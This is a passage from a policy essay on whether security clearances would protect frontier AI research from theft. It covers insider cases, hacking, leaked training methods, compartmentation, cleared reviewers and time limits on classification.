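A clearance requirement would have kept Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets, away from the work because he was a Chinese citizen. But it would also have excluded every other non-citizen, and its citizenship rule would not have excluded Montes, Hanssen, Zhao or Schulte, who were all Americans. Ding pasted Google's code into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Better monitoring could have caught this regardless of his citizenship.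 The threat of prison doesn't depend on clearances either, since American law already allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government.

**Remote intrusion.** Clearing a company's engineers doesn't stop a hacker from exploiting a flaw in its software. An isolated network would help, but a company can build one without clearing anybody, as the SL5 standard proposes. Hackers have also targeted the clearance system itself. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen the background files of about 22 million people from its personnel office. Those files described debts, affairs and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to approach. Clearing thousands of AI researchers would create similar files on them.

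**Leaked ideas** are the hardest route to close. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work from weights to the methods behind them. A file of weights is very large and can be guarded in one place, but a useful training method may fit into a short conversation or on a whiteboard. The paper identified 44 ways to steal such methods, and the experts consulted for it worried most about people. Even the weakest attackers, for instance, could exploit former employees.

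The report's main remedy is compartmentation, so that no single insider can give everything away. It calls for cleared staff or an equivalent check only at the highest of its five levels, and describes this as a more direct but still imperfect defence against a planted employee. That level also rules out remote work, restricts travel and might require people to live on site. Montes is a warning here too, because she took no documents home but memorised what she read at work and typed it up in the evening.

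The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against capable states and would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the measures were worthwhile. Their views on lost productivity deserve some caution, since only one of the workshop's 20 participants attended as an expert in AI research, and only one as an expert in AI safety.

Clearances look most useful for the small number of people who could copy the weights or who know how the whole system fits together, and only if the company has already closed the easier routes to theft. Even for them, much of the benefit comes from information in the government's files. An agency could pass on a warning from those files without classifying anyone's research.

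### Ways to limit the spread of secrecy

If more research becomes secret, several arrangements could keep the secrecy from spreading further than necessary. Most have precedents outside AI, and AI companies already use a few.

A **separate cleared subsidiary** is the most familiar arrangement. BAE Systems, a British company, has long done classified American work through a US arm with its own security rules, and Google has a public-sector subsidiary for its government business. This works for deployment, where a small team installs a finished model, but poorly for research, because moving the most advanced work into the subsidiary would shut out the parent company's researchers.

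**Unclassified summaries** let agencies share a result more widely than its source. Intelligence agencies often write reports with a "tear line", below which the text is safe to share more widely. Anthropic's nuclear classifier depends on the same idea, but the government took about a year to produce the warning signs it is based on, and a busy or embarrassed agency may not write a summary at all. A deadline for each summary would help, and AI companies could ask for one in their contracts.

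**Cleared outside reviewers** can test claims that readers of a summary would otherwise have to take on trust. A good precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that studied the NSA's mass collection of phone records and concluded in an unclassified 2014 report that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. But the government can also disable its reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving too few for it to do most of its work. Independent review of frontier models by cleared outsiders remains mostly a proposal. Under the August 2026 framework, government officials examine the models instead.

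The easiest measure would be for AI companies to publish how many of their staff hold clearances. The government has published such totals for the whole country, roughly four million people in the late 2010s, but no leading AI company publishes its own. A foreign spy would learn very little from a yearly count and the share of research staff it represents, but employees, investors and Congress could use it to see whether classified work was still a sideline. Companies might need their government customers' permission to publish it.

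Classification has time limits, but they are far too long for most AI research. Officials who classify something must normally set a date for its release, often ten years ahead and sometimes 25. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A contractor's employee waits roughly that long for a first Top Secret clearance, so a secret training method could be out of date before a new hire was allowed to read about it.

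A one-year limit would fit better, but it can fail if agencies routinely renew it, as patent law shows. Secrecy orders on American patent applications lapse after a year unless the government renews them, and they can cover inventions a company paid for itself. Agencies renew most of them, so more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. An AI version would need to make renewal harder than release, for example by requiring a named official to explain in writing what harm publication would still do.
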